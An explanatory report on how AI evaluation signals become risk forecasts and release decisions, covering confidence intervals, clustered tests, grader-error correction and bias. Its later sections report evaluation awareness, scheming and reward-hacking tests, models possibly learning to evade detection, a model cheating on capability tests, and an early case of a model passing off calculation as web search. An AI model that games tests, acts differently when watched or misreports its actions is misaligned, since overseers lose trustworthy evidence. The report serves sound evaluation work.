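# From AI evaluation results to calibrated risk forecasts and release decisions

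## What has to happen between a test result and a release decision?

Companies that build AI models test them before release, and sometimes outside evaluators, such as government institutes and research groups, do too. In some tests, the model answers exam questions on virology or computer security. In others, it works in a simulated office, and evaluators check whether it deletes files without permission. Each test produces a raw measurement, called an evaluation signal, which can be a task score, a count of failures, or a label from a grader (the person or model that judges whether an output shows the behaviour under study). Once it has these signals, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back.

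Test results alone are not enough to decide whether to release a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that benchmark results cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains the gap with an example. A system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But real attacks and real office work do not come from that set, so the score may not predict how the system will perform on them.

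### Capability, propensity and harm

A capability is what a system can do, and how well, under given conditions. A propensity is what the system tends to do when it has several options. Harm is the real-world damage that results, such as lost money, a leaked medical record, or an injury.

A case from OpenAI's ChatGPT illustrates capability, propensity and harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a web search. Operating a browser is a capability, while presenting a calculation as a search is a propensity, and the researchers could count how often that happened. Harm would depend on whether a user then relied on the supposed search, which can't be determined by counting model outputs.

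Some experimental evidence supports measuring capability and propensity separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge). Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. One item offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance or $500 with a 1% chance. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that is too risk-seeking or too risk-averse chooses badly even if it can calculate them. These traits are much milder than deception or sabotage, so the result supports the distinction more than it supports any way of measuring dangerous tendencies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that judging how likely a dangerous capability is to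 cause harm requires assessing propensity, and that the science of assessing both capabilities and propensities is still nascent.

A successful test proves that a system can do a task, but a failed test doesn't prove that it can't, because the evaluators may have missed the right prompt or tool. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. The size of the harm also depends heavily on where the system is used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a narrow capability can matter a great deal when it works through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision.

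### Estimation, forecasting, decision

The work between a signal and a release falls into three stages.

Estimation turns noisy results into a quantity with a range around it. A failure count depends on which cases happened to be in the test and on the grader's mistakes, so this stage should produce a statement such as "under these test conditions, the behaviour occurs in roughly this share of sessions, give or take this much".

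Forecasting uses the estimate from testing to predict what will happen in deployment. It has to allow for distribution shift (a difference between the inputs or conditions of testing and those of deployment) and for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour). The forecast should be a claim that later events can show to be wrong.

Deciding whether to release a model means comparing the consequences of the available actions, so a forecast of 200 bad sessions a month is not enough on its own. Release may still be the better choice if the current model does worse, but waiting may be better if a two-week delay would fix the fault.

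Williams and colleagues at OpenAI built a procedure for the company's own models that goes through all three. They sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations, cut each conversation off after the sampled message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. A grader with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share of bad replies is the estimate, and the researchers also use it as their forecast of the rate after release. Decision-makers can consult the forecast, and if the model is released, the same grader labels real traffic so that anyone with access can compare the forecast with the observed rate. Using the estimate this way assumes that next month's conversations will resemble last month's. Their paper, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts among the things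 that could make this assumption fail.

Much safety testing skips the risk forecast between the test result and the release decision. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual workflow for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do them, and trigger an action, such as withholding release, if it succeeds. They don't estimate a probability at any step. Going from proxy to action relies on three assumptions: that the evaluators thought of the relevant threats, that a system that fails the proxy would also fail the real task, and that the testers elicited everything the model can do. Such a threshold may be the best available tool when nobody can forecast well, but whoever sets it is still making some sort of forecast without stating it.

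Established risk management follows a similar order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews standards in which risk analysis determines severity and likelihood, and risk evaluation then compares the result with criteria the organisation set beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the organisation adds protections and reassesses it, so a product may go through several rounds before release.

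### What a forecast target has to specify

A forecast target is the exact event or rate someone is predicting. "The assistant will be safe" is not a target, because people could always dispute whether it came true. "Harmful actions will occur at a rate of 20 per 100,000" is closer, but it still lacks a population, period, exposure and set of safeguards.

The population is the set of users and uses that the forecast covers. For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, employees' conversations, temporary chats, traffic from outside software and from OpenAI's coding product, and any conversation with an attached file. They say their rates best represent the remaining conversations. A developer who applied the same figure to companies running the model as an unattended coding agent would be forecasting for a population that the study did not sample.

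The period a forecast covers matters because how people use a model changes, and so does the product. Developers rewrite the model's standing instructions and connect new tools to it, so a forecast for the first month should not be treated as a forecast for the first year.

Exposure is the number of uses over which a failure could occur, and it needs a unit, such as a reply or a session. Williams and colleagues grade one reply at a time. If 20 in 100,000 replies are bad and a session contains ten replies, then up to 200 in 100,000 sessions will contain a bad reply. Both figures describe the same behaviour, and a reader who confuses them will be wrong by up to a factor of ten.

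Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities sometimes test a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets a service with safeguards such as output filters, monitoring, confirmation prompts and limits on who gets access. Results from the unprotected version give some indication of what the model could do if misused, but very little indication of how often the protected service will fail.

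### A rate is different from the chance of at least one event

The meaning of a probability depends on how the event is defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a 40% chance of rain. The figure could mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar days, or that rain should fall for about 40% of today, in which case some rain is almost certain. The paper then applies the point to AI. The chance that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over people and time.

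The accumulation follows a short formula. Let p be the probability of failure in one use. The use passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If uses are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is very nearly 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. With a failure rate of one in a million, the results are:

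| Independent uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

A one-in-a-million failure is therefore likely, but far from certain, to occur in a million uses. There is a 37% chance that it never occurs, a 37% chance that it occurs exactly once and a 26% chance that it occurs more than once. Testing can miss failures that later appear in deployment because, as the top row shows, this failure has only a 2% chance of occurring even once in 20,000 test sessions. Williams and colleagues describe a rarer, catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the same formula, there is about a 90% chance that it would not appear in a simulation of 1 million conversations.

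The 63% figure assumes that sessions fail independently, and in actual use they often don't. Suppose that sessions come in batches of 100 with a common cause of failure, such as a faulty software update, so that all 100 fail or none do. Each session still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and a million sessions still produce one failure on average. But there are now only 10,000 independent batches, so the chance of any failure in the month drops from 63% to about 1%. When a failure does occur, it affects all 100 sessions in the batch.

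### Risk and calibration

The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 and Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act both define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but neither specifies how to combine them. The simplest method, as Gasiola and colleagues explain, is to calculate expected risk by multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adding up the products. This can make a very unlikely catastrophe look minor. With invented figures, 200 errors a month that cost €50 each give an expected monthly loss of €10,000, and so does a one-in-100,000 monthly chance of losing €1 billion. Few people would manage those two situations in the same way. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies assessing severity first and then probability.

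Some harms, such as damage to free expression, have no natural price, so evaluators often score them with points from a rubric. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore separately reports how often the model refuses harmful queries and how severe its answers are when it complies. A reader who saw only the severity could not tell a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. Multiplying the compliance rate by the severity gives a composite score in rubric points per query, but rubric points alone can't be converted into a probability of real-world harm.

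A forecaster is calibrated when, over many forecasts, events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Forecasts of rates are calibrated when the predicted rates agree with the rates later observed in use.

Checking this requires a series of forecasts and a scoring rule, because a forecast of 63% is compatible with a single month with or without a failure. Some of the checking can happen before release. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes giving a developer one set of test results and having it predict the outcomes of a second set without running it. If the developer does little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about its own model, a regulator has reason to be cautious, though Chan allows that running more tests might sometimes be a better use of the effort.

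### An invented example: 4 in 20,000

Suppose a company has built an assistant that takes actions for its users, such as sending messages and changing files. The company expects 1 million sessions a month. Before release, it runs 20,000 test sessions chosen to represent expected use, and a grader flags 4 harmful actions, each in a different session.

The quick calculation divides 4 by 20,000 to get 0.02%, or 20 per 100,000, and multiplies by a million to get 200 flagged sessions a month. At that rate the chance of at least one is so close to 100% that it is useless as a forecast target, and the monthly count is the thing to predict. Before anyone can act on the figure of 200, though, they need to know a number of things:

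- What did the grader's instructions count as harmful? A message sent to the wrong colleague and a deleted payroll file may carry the same label.
- How often is the grader wrong, both about the 4 sessions it flagged and about the 19,996 it passed?
- How different might the count have been in another 20,000 sessions, by luck alone?
- Representative of whom, and of when? The sessions may come from customers of an older, weaker assistant, who never asked it to do anything difficult.
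- Did the model behave as it will in use, with real tools that sometimes break, or did it recognise a test?
- Which safeguards were running, and will the same ones run after release?
- Is 1 million sessions a firm figure? It is itself a forecast, and a popular product could double it.
- Do the 4 flagged sessions share a cause? One fault in one tool might account for all of them, and might be easy to repair.
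- How many flagged actions end in harm that somebody suffers, and how many does the user notice and reverse?
- What rarer and worse failures could a sample of this size have missed?

The company also needs to compare the new assistant with what it would otherwise run. If its current assistant produces 500 such sessions a month, counted the same way, replacing it would prevent about 300 of them. If the current one produces 50, the new one would add about 150, and someone has to say what users get in return.

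## How precise is a measured failure rate?

If the company in the invented example ran another 20,000 sessions with the same model and the same kind of users, it would probably not get exactly 4 flagged sessions again, but might get 2 or 7. This variation is random error, and it shrinks as evaluators run more independent tests. Faulty tests, or a model that detects it is being tested, cause errors that don't shrink this way. The calculations below leave out those errors but include the grader's mistakes, because evaluators can measure and correct for them.

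### The standard error of a proportion

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. Evaluators want to know the average over that larger set, and the measured score is an estimate of it. If a share p of n independent tests fail, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) is

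√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the company's estimate of 20 per 100,000, the standard error is 10 per 100,000.

When failures are rare, the standard error divided by the failure rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed. This ratio is 50% with four failures and 10% with 100. At a rate of 20 failures per 100,000 sessions, the company would need about 500,000 test sessions to see 100 failures.

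The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 0.4 to 40 per 100,000. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more closely as the number of results grows. With only 4 failures, the estimate's distribution is still lopsided, so the interval is unreliable.

### Intervals for small counts

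Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to test 95% confidence intervals based on the bell curve. They drew 100 true accuracy values at random between 0 and 1, and for each value generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 questions to 100. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of datasets. With 100 questions, the intervals did so in only 92.5%, and with fewer questions they did worse. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point.

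The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all accuracy values, and it is larger when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the test has 100 questions. About 37% of such tests will contain no failures, and each of those will produce an interval from 0 to 0. Bowyer and colleagues warn about tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For rare failures, though, the number of failures matters more than the number of trials, so 20,000 sessions with 4 failures are still a small sample.

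Standard software includes better methods. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains the true rates that are compatible with the count. Its upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which 4 or more would have a 2.5% chance. The Wilson interval is an approximation that works well with small counts.

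A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, k failures in n tests give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For the 4 failures in 20,000 tests in the example, this is Beta(5, 19,997), and the interval is its middle 95%.

| Method | 95% interval for 4 in 20,000, per 100,000 |
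|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.4 to 40 |
| Wilson | 8 to 51 |
| Exact | 5 to 51 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 8 to 51 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is usually a little wider than it needs to be. The choice among these three hardly matters here, because a company worried about harm will care most about the upper end, which is about 51 per 100,000 sessions in all three. The bell curve gives an upper end of 40. At 1 million sessions a month, the exact interval implies an expected count of roughly 50 to 510 flagged sessions.

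The intervals differ in meaning as well as in width. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their exact intervals and about 95% of their Wilson intervals would contain the true rate. A Bayesian interval contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior was reasonable. A company could get a narrower interval by basing the prior on results from its earlier models, but that interval can mislead if the new model differs from the old ones.

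### When a test finds no failures

A model with failure rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 10,000 tests could still fail in up to about 3 of every 10,000 uses, at the 95% confidence level. If the company had found no harm in its 20,000 sessions, it could have ruled out only rates above 15 per 100,000, so there could still have been up to 150 harmful sessions a month.

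Evaluators can also use the rule to work out how much testing a claim needs. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, they need 3 million tests without a single failure. A grader that misses some failures raises the number of tests needed. If it catches 80% of them, 10,000 tests with no detected failures only rule out rates above 3.75 in 10,000.

### Tests that share a source

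All of these formulas assume that the tests are independent. Many evaluations break that assumption because test cases take a lot of work to write, so evaluators get several out of each source. A reading test has several questions about the same passage, and a safety test may repeat one scenario with different names and places. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably get several questions wrong, so the second question about a passage provides less new information than the first.

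Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions from the same cluster:

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in one cluster, and s̄ is the overall average. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

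Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM consists of school maths problems translated into several languages.

| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of independent questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The ratio for RACE-H is close to 1, so evaluators have to calculate the correction for each benchmark instead of assuming a standard one.

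The effect can be larger for rare failures. Suppose the company's 20,000 sessions came from 5,000 templates with 4 near-identical variants each, and the 4 flagged sessions are the 4 variants of one template. If variants always pass or fail together, the company has seen 1 failure in 5,000 independent tests. The estimate is still 20 per 100,000, but the exact interval widens from 5–51 to about 0.5–111 per 100,000.

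Language models choose their words partly at random, so evaluators often run each question several times and average the scores. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the overall score, but even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of it, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Running 2,000 scenarios ten times each therefore gives a less precise estimate than running 20,000 different scenarios once each.

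Clusters are not always labelled. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for them by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping prompts whose numbers were close. On four sets of security attacks, they found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping also changed the average success rates. For one type of attack, the rates were 31% against one small model and 21% against another when every prompt counted equally. When each group counted once, they were about 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference between the models came from counting similar prompts separately.

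Counting every group once, however, suits the question "how many kinds of attack work?" better than "how often will attacks succeed?". For the second question, each group should count in proportion to how often it will occur in use. Llewellyn and colleagues' intervals also cover only the groups in the benchmark, so they don't account for other kinds of attack.

### Sharing information across tasks

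An overall rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the company's sessions cover ten types of task, with 2,000 sessions each. Of the 4 flagged sessions, 3 involved managing files and 1 involved sending messages. Estimating each type separately gives rates of 150 per 100,000 for files, 50 for messages and 0 for the other eight types. The zeros are unreliable, because the rule of three gives an upper limit of 150 per 100,000 for each of those types. Assuming that all ten types have the same rate gives 20 per 100,000 for each, which ignores a possible problem with files.

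A hierarchical model is a compromise between these two approaches. It assumes that the ten rates are different but come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution from all the data together. Each type's estimate then moves towards the average, and it moves further when the type has little data of its own. Statisticians call this partial pooling. As a simplified version, suppose the common distribution carries as much weight as 5,000 extra sessions with 1 failure, which is the overall rate of 20 per 100,000. The estimates are:

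- files: (3 + 1)/(2,000 + 5,000), or 57 per 100,000
- messages: (1 + 1)/7,000, or 29 per 100,000
- each of the other eight types: (0 + 1)/7,000, or 14 per 100,000

The average over the ten types is still 20. The weight of 5,000 is an assumption. A full hierarchical model estimates it from how much the types differ, but 4 failures contain little information about that, so the result would depend heavily on the prior.

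*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the UK's AI Security Institute built for such models. One worked example uses the answers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% on reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. With this much data, partial pooling barely moved either figure, but it made more difference to the overall score. A simple average of all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning, while the hierarchical model places overall performance midway between the two domains. Either figure is the right forecast for a product only if its users ask for coding and reasoning in the proportions that figure assumes.

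Another example in *HiBayES* is closer to the testing of agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model passed either every attempt or none. A statistical model fitted the data much better when it gave each task its own success rate. This is the clustering problem again, because if the first attempt at a task nearly determines the results of the other nine, evaluators learn little more from ten attempts than from one.

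*HiBayES* (Luettgau et al.) treats two models as equivalent when the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule needs caution in safety work because a very small test gives wide intervals, so one can contain the other even when the models' true failure rates differ. A company that wants to claim a new model is no worse than the old one should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the interval for the difference rules it out.

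### Comparing two models

Companies often want to know whether a new model is better than the current one, and they can answer this more precisely by giving both models the same tests. Some tests are harder than others, and when both models face the same ones, much of the effect of difficulty cancels out. For models A and B,

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

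The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same tests. In Miller's example, two fictional models score 65.5% and 63.0% on the same 5,000 maths questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the 2.5-point difference is also 0.7 points. It would be 1.0 points if the models had answered different questions.

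Pairing can matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose each assistant is given 20,000 sessions, and 10 of the current assistant's sessions are flagged as failures, compared with 4 of the new one's. If the two assistants had different sessions and were equally prone to failure, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen about 18% of the time, so the company couldn't conclude much. But suppose they had the same sessions, and the new assistant failed only in 4 of the 10 where the current one failed. The new assistant then did better in all 6 sessions where their results differed. If neither assistant were better, a result that one-sided would be as likely as six coin flips all landing the same way, which happens about 3% of the time.

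Testing several candidate versions also brings the risk that one will look better by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 questions and compared every pair at the usual 5% significance level. In 19% of simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. On real answers from six models to 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 after it.

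### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far, every flagged session has counted as a harmful one. In practice the grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful sessions that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. If the true rate of harm is r, the sensitivity is s and the false-positive rate is f, then

observed rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

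Solving for r gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

r = (observed rate − f)/(s − f)

Suppose the company's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10 per 100,000. The observed rate is 20 per 100,000, so the corrected estimate is (20 − 10)/0.8, or about 12.5 per 100,000. Of the 4 flags in 20,000 sessions, about 2 should be false positives. If the other 2 are 80% of the real failures, the estimated total is 2.5 failures, which is the same rate.

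Applying the formula to both ends of the exact interval gives the range. A rate can't be negative, so the lower end, (5 − 10)/0.8, becomes 0. The upper end is (51 − 10)/0.8, or about 51. If the company knew the grader's error rates exactly, the true rate could lie anywhere from 0 to about 51 per 100,000. At 1 million sessions a month, the corrected estimate is 125 harmful sessions instead of 200, with a range from 0 to about 510.

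The correction did not halve the lower end of the interval and hardly moved the upper end. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Raw grader results overstate failure rates below f/(f + 1 − s), where false alarms outnumber missed failures, and understate rates above it, where missed failures are more common. This threshold is about 50 per 100,000 for the company's grader.

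The true failure rate could be zero, the lower end of the range. Even if the assistant never did anything harmful, the grader would produce an average of 2 false alarms in 20,000 sessions, and 4 or more about 14% of the time.

### Uncertainty in the grader's own error rates

Nobody knows a grader's error rates exactly. Evaluators estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of cases that people have labelled and the grader has labelled too. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

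[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

Here p is the observed rate in n tests, m₀ is the number of harmless cases in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of harmful ones. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, the corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw grader results almost never contained it, except at a few values where the two kinds of mistake happened to cancel.

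Suppose the company tested its grader on 10,000 harmless sessions and 50 harmful ones, and the grader flagged 1 of the harmless sessions and 40 of the harmful ones. The first two terms in the variance formula are then equal, and the third is about 200 times smaller. The standard error of the corrected rate rises from 12.5 to about 18 per 100,000, almost entirely because of uncertainty in the false-positive rate. The exact interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.3 to 56 per 100,000, and across that range the corrected estimate falls from 25 to 0 per 100,000. The interval for the sensitivity runs from 66% to 90%, but across that range the estimate only varies between 11 and 15 per 100,000.

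For rare failures, then, the company should worry mainly about false alarms. It can remove them by having people read all 4 flagged sessions, and the calculation then no longer needs the false-positive rate. If the readers confirm 2 failures in the 20,000 sessions, dividing by a sensitivity of 80% again gives 12.5 per 100,000. The range is now about 1.5 to 45 instead of 0 to 51, provided that the readers are right and the sensitivity is exact.

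Missed failures are harder to find by having people read sessions. If people read 1,000 sessions that the grader passed and found nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 300 missed failures per 100,000 passed sessions. Evaluators therefore have to measure the grader's sensitivity on a set of known failures. If they wrote those failures themselves, the failures may be more obvious than real ones.

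In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues also examined seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough to beat dropping the grader and using the human labels as the test. On an easier benchmark, one of the same graders was accurate enough.

The correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the variance grows with 1/(s − f)² and recommends that evaluators report s − f before anyone trusts a corrected figure. This check is useful but not sufficient when failures are rare. The company's grader has an s − f of almost 0.8, which is high, but its false alarms could still account for every flagged session.

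Fiedler's main concern is reusing one calibration set for several models. Lee and colleagues assume that a grader makes the same mistakes whichever model wrote the answers. Fiedler tested this assumption on Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. For one grader, the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models made the better one appear worse, and the interval excluded the true value.

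An alternative method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the grader's results to make the estimate more precise. It performed better in Fiedler's simulations, which gave each model its own calibration data. Lee and colleagues show that its standard version is biased when failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test. This difference is almost unavoidable when failures are rare, because a random sample of a few hundred sessions would probably contain none, so evaluators have to add known failures. The Rogan and Gladen formula therefore suits rare failures better, but a company comparing its new assistant with its old one should measure the grader's mistakes separately on each.

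*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which compared a model's behaviour under different test conditions, concludes that 48 calibration cases per condition are too few to correct precisely for a grader's mistakes. In one comparison, the correction reduced the measured difference from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, while the study's primary rater had found 7.0. The study represents the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity (1 minus the false-positive rate) each by a Beta distribution, draws 200,000 combinations, and calculates the corrected difference for each. A grader that made no mistakes in a small sample is therefore not treated as perfect. For example, a grader that caught all of 20 known failures could still be missing up to 14% of failures.

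Much of the simulation work also studies graders that are too inaccurate to measure rare failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates graders that recognise 60% to 80% of negative cases. At 80%, a grader would flag about 20,000 of every 100,000 harmless sessions, enough to obscure 12.5 real failures. Many evaluators don't correct for the grader's errors at all. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the normal practice in AI evaluation as either reporting no uncertainty or running statistics directly on raw grader scores.

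Human labels can also be wrong, and when counts are small, each label matters more. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, changing 7 labels out of 600 would have erased one of the measured differences. In the invented example, if a reader relabels one flagged session, the raw estimate changes by 5 per 100,000, or 50 sessions a month.

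## What errors remain however many tests are run?

A bias is an error that pushes results in the same direction in every test, so running more tests doesn't average it out. Suppose the company's new assistant behaves better in testing than in use, with a measured rate of 20 flagged sessions per 100,000 in testing and a true rate of 40 in use. The exact interval from 20,000 sessions, 5 to 51 per 100,000, includes the true rate. If the company ran 2 million sessions and the grader flagged 400, the interval would shrink to about 18 to 22 and exclude it.

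A common measure of total error combines bias with the standard error:

root mean squared error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With a bias of 20 per 100,000 and a standard error of 10, the total (root-mean-square) error is about 22. Running a hundred times as many sessions reduces the standard error to 1 but lowers the total error by only about a tenth, to just over 20.

Evaluators can't detect a bias from test results alone, because an unbiased test could have produced the same results. But they can often work out the bias's likely direction, and they can estimate its size by changing the suspected cause and testing again.

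### Evaluation awareness

Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour and also measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They collected the model's replies to real ChatGPT users, its replies in a simulated deployment built from earlier real conversations, and its work on standard tests. Some of these tests checked for scheming (covertly working against instructions or oversight) or reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly), and others measured capability. They then had a separate run of GPT-5.2 classify each transcript as real use or a test. They used other monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and reasoning about how its work would be overseen or scored.

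| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The first column shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when someone asks it to look for one. Its judgements relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The column doesn't show that the model noticed these features while it was working, or that it would have acted differently without them.

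Remarks about being tested are closer to evidence of what the model noticed, but their frequency varied greatly between sets of tests. Nearly all the remarks behind the 26.8% average came from one set of about 6,000 scheming tests, where the rate was 44%. Eight of the other 14 sets produced none. Reporting only the average would hide this difference.

Williams and colleagues also had monitor models read the model's reasoning and actions, then rate how much its reasoning about oversight affected its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 50.5 for scheming tests, 72.7 for reward-hacking tests and 0.08 for real conversations. To show that awareness changes behaviour, researchers would still have to alter the model's awareness while keeping the task the same.

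*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from such experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved in tests. But in experiments from 2025, reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from models recognising the tests. The 2025 result is more relevant to developers measuring covert behaviour, and it gives them good reason not to assume that the effect is zero.

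A model that recognizes it is being tested will usually look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become "optimistic upper bounds", although it also finds that how well a model detects tests can differ substantially from how much it changes its behavior in them.

One way to limit the error is to compare sessions in which the model mentions a possible test with sessions in which it doesn't. Suppose the company's assistant mentions a possible test in 5,000 of its 20,000 sessions, and all 4 flagged sessions are among the other 15,000. If failures would have been equally common in both groups had the model not suspected a test, the better estimate is 4 in 15,000, or 27 per 100,000. Without that assumption, all 5,000 sessions could have gone wrong in real use, and the upper limit would be about 25%, which is too high to be useful.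 The comparison also fails if the model recognises tests without mentioning them.

Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by building tests from real conversations and measuring how recognisable they are. In Williams and colleagues' study, the simulated deployment was about as recognisable as real use. That result is limited to chat conversations with GPT-5.2 as the detector, and a more capable model might find differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

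Models' awareness of being tested also makes improvements harder to interpret. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning substantially about the test environment. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

### Scoring choices

METR's main problem in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was deciding what to count as a success. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

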